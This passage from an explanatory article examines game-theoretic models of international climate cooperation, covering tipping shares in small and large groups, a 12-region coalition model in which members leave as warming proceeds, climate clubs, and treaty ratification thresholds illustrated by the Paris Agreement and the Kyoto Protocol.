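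The equations for random groups show why timing could matter. At c = 0.1 and r = 1, the tipping share is 12 per cent in groups of six and 45 per cent in groups of 48. If countries switched from small agreements to a large one when 30 per cent were contributing, cooperation would collapse, whereas it would survive a switch at 50 per cent. Even then, it would settle at 53 per cent instead of the 74 per cent that the small groups could have reached. In this example, the switch is therefore worth making only if a large agreement achieves something that small ones cannot, such as preventing industries from moving to countries without limits.

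With two levels, people must also agree on where to contribute. Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2026), in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, point out that willing cooperators can still fail if some contribute locally and others globally. A country that has already paid for a regional project may have less money or enthusiasm left for the global one.

### A coalition that shrinks as the danger grows

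Economists usually ask instead whether a coalition is stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 12 world regions in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*. In their model, emissions raise the temperature, which can trigger a tipping event, an abrupt change in the climate that doubles the damage from warming.

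The event becomes possible at 2°C of warming. Its yearly probability rises by about 0.7 percentage points for each degree above that, reaching roughly 0.35 per cent at 2.5°C. Regions inside the coalition choose their emissions to maximise their total payoff, while each region outside maximises only its own. Shared technology, investment and trade also raise members' productivity, by up to 0.6 per cent if every region joins.

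All 12 regions belong to the coalition at first, but it shrinks as the world warms. India leaves around 2046, when the temperature reaches 2°C, and a group of other Asian countries leaves after the tipping event, which occurs in 2060 in the simulation. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the other high-income countries stay throughout. With a different formula for damages, the European Union and the other high-income countries also leave for a time.

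In the collective-risk dilemma, greater risk makes cooperation easier. In Cai and colleagues' model, the threat of tipping lowers emissions if membership stays the same, but it also makes free-riding more attractive, and they find that total emissions rise as a result. This is probably because a decisive contribution in the collective-risk dilemma removes the whole risk at once, while a region's cuts in their model only make tipping a little less likely in any given year, and much of the benefit goes to others. Uncertainty about the threshold reduced contributions in the experiments for the same reason.

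They compared two ways of keeping the coalition together, a 0.6 per cent bonus for members and a 0.6 per cent penalty for outsiders. Both supported coalitions of similar size. The bonus left the regions better off in total, while the penalty cut emissions more, particularly around the tipping event. The penalty's advantage shrank when members had to bear half the losses it imposed. Payments between members also helped by compensating regions that would otherwise have left.

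Which regions joined the coalition mattered as much as how many did. A coalition of the four advanced regions hardly reduced emissions compared with no coalition, whereas one made up of the eight emerging and developing regions came close to the result with all 12. A small coalition of rich countries could therefore be very stable without doing much for the climate. The model allows only one coalition at a time, so Cai and colleagues could not test whether several would do better. When more than one coalition was stable, they also selected the one with the highest total payoff, which may make the prospects look better than they are.

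Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, assume that members take only partial account of each other's interests, and find that a coalition that starts small can grow large over time. They also find a trade-off between narrow agreements that demand a lot and last, and broad ones that demand little and end sooner. Asking less of members seems a plausible way to attract them. A laboratory experiment in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* partly supports this, since few players joined when members had to act fully in their common interest.

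Who starts the club may matter too. Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017) simulated climate clubs in *The Club Approach* and found that a club was especially likely to last and grow if the United States and the European Union founded it. Broad participation became possible under many conditions when the club offered benefits only to members and countries promised to do more if others joined. These founders resemble hubs, but other countries respond to what they can offer or withhold instead of copying the richest player.

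### Real treaties and their thresholds

Santos and Pacheco compare the success threshold to the minimum number of ratifications that many treaties need before they take effect. The Paris Agreement, for example, required ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of global emissions. It met both conditions within a year of its adoption in December 2015. But meeting this threshold only brings the treaty into force. The climate is no safer until countries cut their emissions, and under the Paris Agreement they decide for themselves how much to cut.

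An entry-into-force rule also changes the payoffs in a way that the standard game leaves out. A country that ratifies early owes nothing under the treaty until enough others have joined, so it does not risk paying in vain. If cooperators pay only when their group reaches its threshold, the difference between their payoff and a defector's becomes

f_C − f_D = b[rΓ(x) − cP(x)]

where P(x) is the probability that at least M − 1 of the others cooperate. When cooperators are rare, a group that reaches its threshold almost always does so by a single contribution, so Γ and P are nearly equal and contributing pays whenever r is greater than c. The tipping share disappears. For groups of 48 with M = 24, c = 0.1 and r = 1, it had been 45 per cent. The lasting share rises only from 53 to 55 per cent, because countries still want others to do the work once success looks likely.

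This suggests that an entry rule mainly helps a treaty get started, although it encourages countries only weakly. If 20 per cent of countries are willing to join, the chance that at least 23 of the other 47 will do so is less than one in 100,000, so an early member can expect to lose or gain almost nothing. The rule also works only if countries comply after the treaty takes effect, which the calculation assumes.

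The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, shows how one country can become decisive. To take effect, it needed ratification by countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with about 36 per cent, decided not to ratify. The others could then not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which had about 17 per cent, and the treaty took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it. In the models, every player has the same chance of being decisive before the groups form, but governments in a real negotiation often know which country's ratification is still needed, and that country can ask for something in return.

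### What records of agreements can measure

A list of treaties and their members forms a hypergraph, with one hyperedge for each treaty. Researchers can use it to count memberships, find hubs and measure how far agreements overlap. They cannot tell from it which countries copy whose policies. It also does not identify who shares a loss, because every country shares the climate whether or not it has signed a treaty. A country may belong to many treaties because it is influential or because it has a large foreign ministry.

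The growth of a coalition is also hard to interpret. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite the Western Climate Initiative as a regional agreement that began with a few US states and expanded into Canada and Mexico. They warned that a larger group would be harder to coordinate. Every US state except California had left by the end of 2011. These departures are weak evidence for the warning because they followed changes of government and a recession, either of which could have broken up a smaller group as well.

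Evidence that coalitions reduce emissions has a similar problem, because countries choose whether to join. Cai and colleagues mention the Powering Past Coal Alliance as a current example. Its member governments promise to phase out coal plants that lack carbon capture. If countries that use little coal are more willing to join, members will have lower coal emissions than non-members even if the alliance changes nothing. Comparing each member before and after it joined would remove some of this bias. But a government might have joined because it had already decided to close its coal plants, or cheaper renewable energy might have made closure attractive at about the same time. Hovi and colleagues quote an assessment that no club had yet brought about transformational change.

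Even a reliable estimate of what one coalition achieved would not measure the effect of network structure, because agreements with different patterns of membership also differ in subject, penalties, funding and the wealth of their members. The Paris Agreement alone combines national pledges, regular reviews and a role for overlapping coalitions of cities, regions and businesses. If global emissions fall, researchers cannot tell how much of the fall came from the overlap, because they cannot observe the same countries with the same technology but different ties. When a country's partners change for reasons unrelated to climate policy, such as a trade bloc admitting a new member, researchers could check whether the country's policies move towards those of its new partners. This would be evidence about copying between countries, but not about whether small groups can avert a loss that everyone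 shares.
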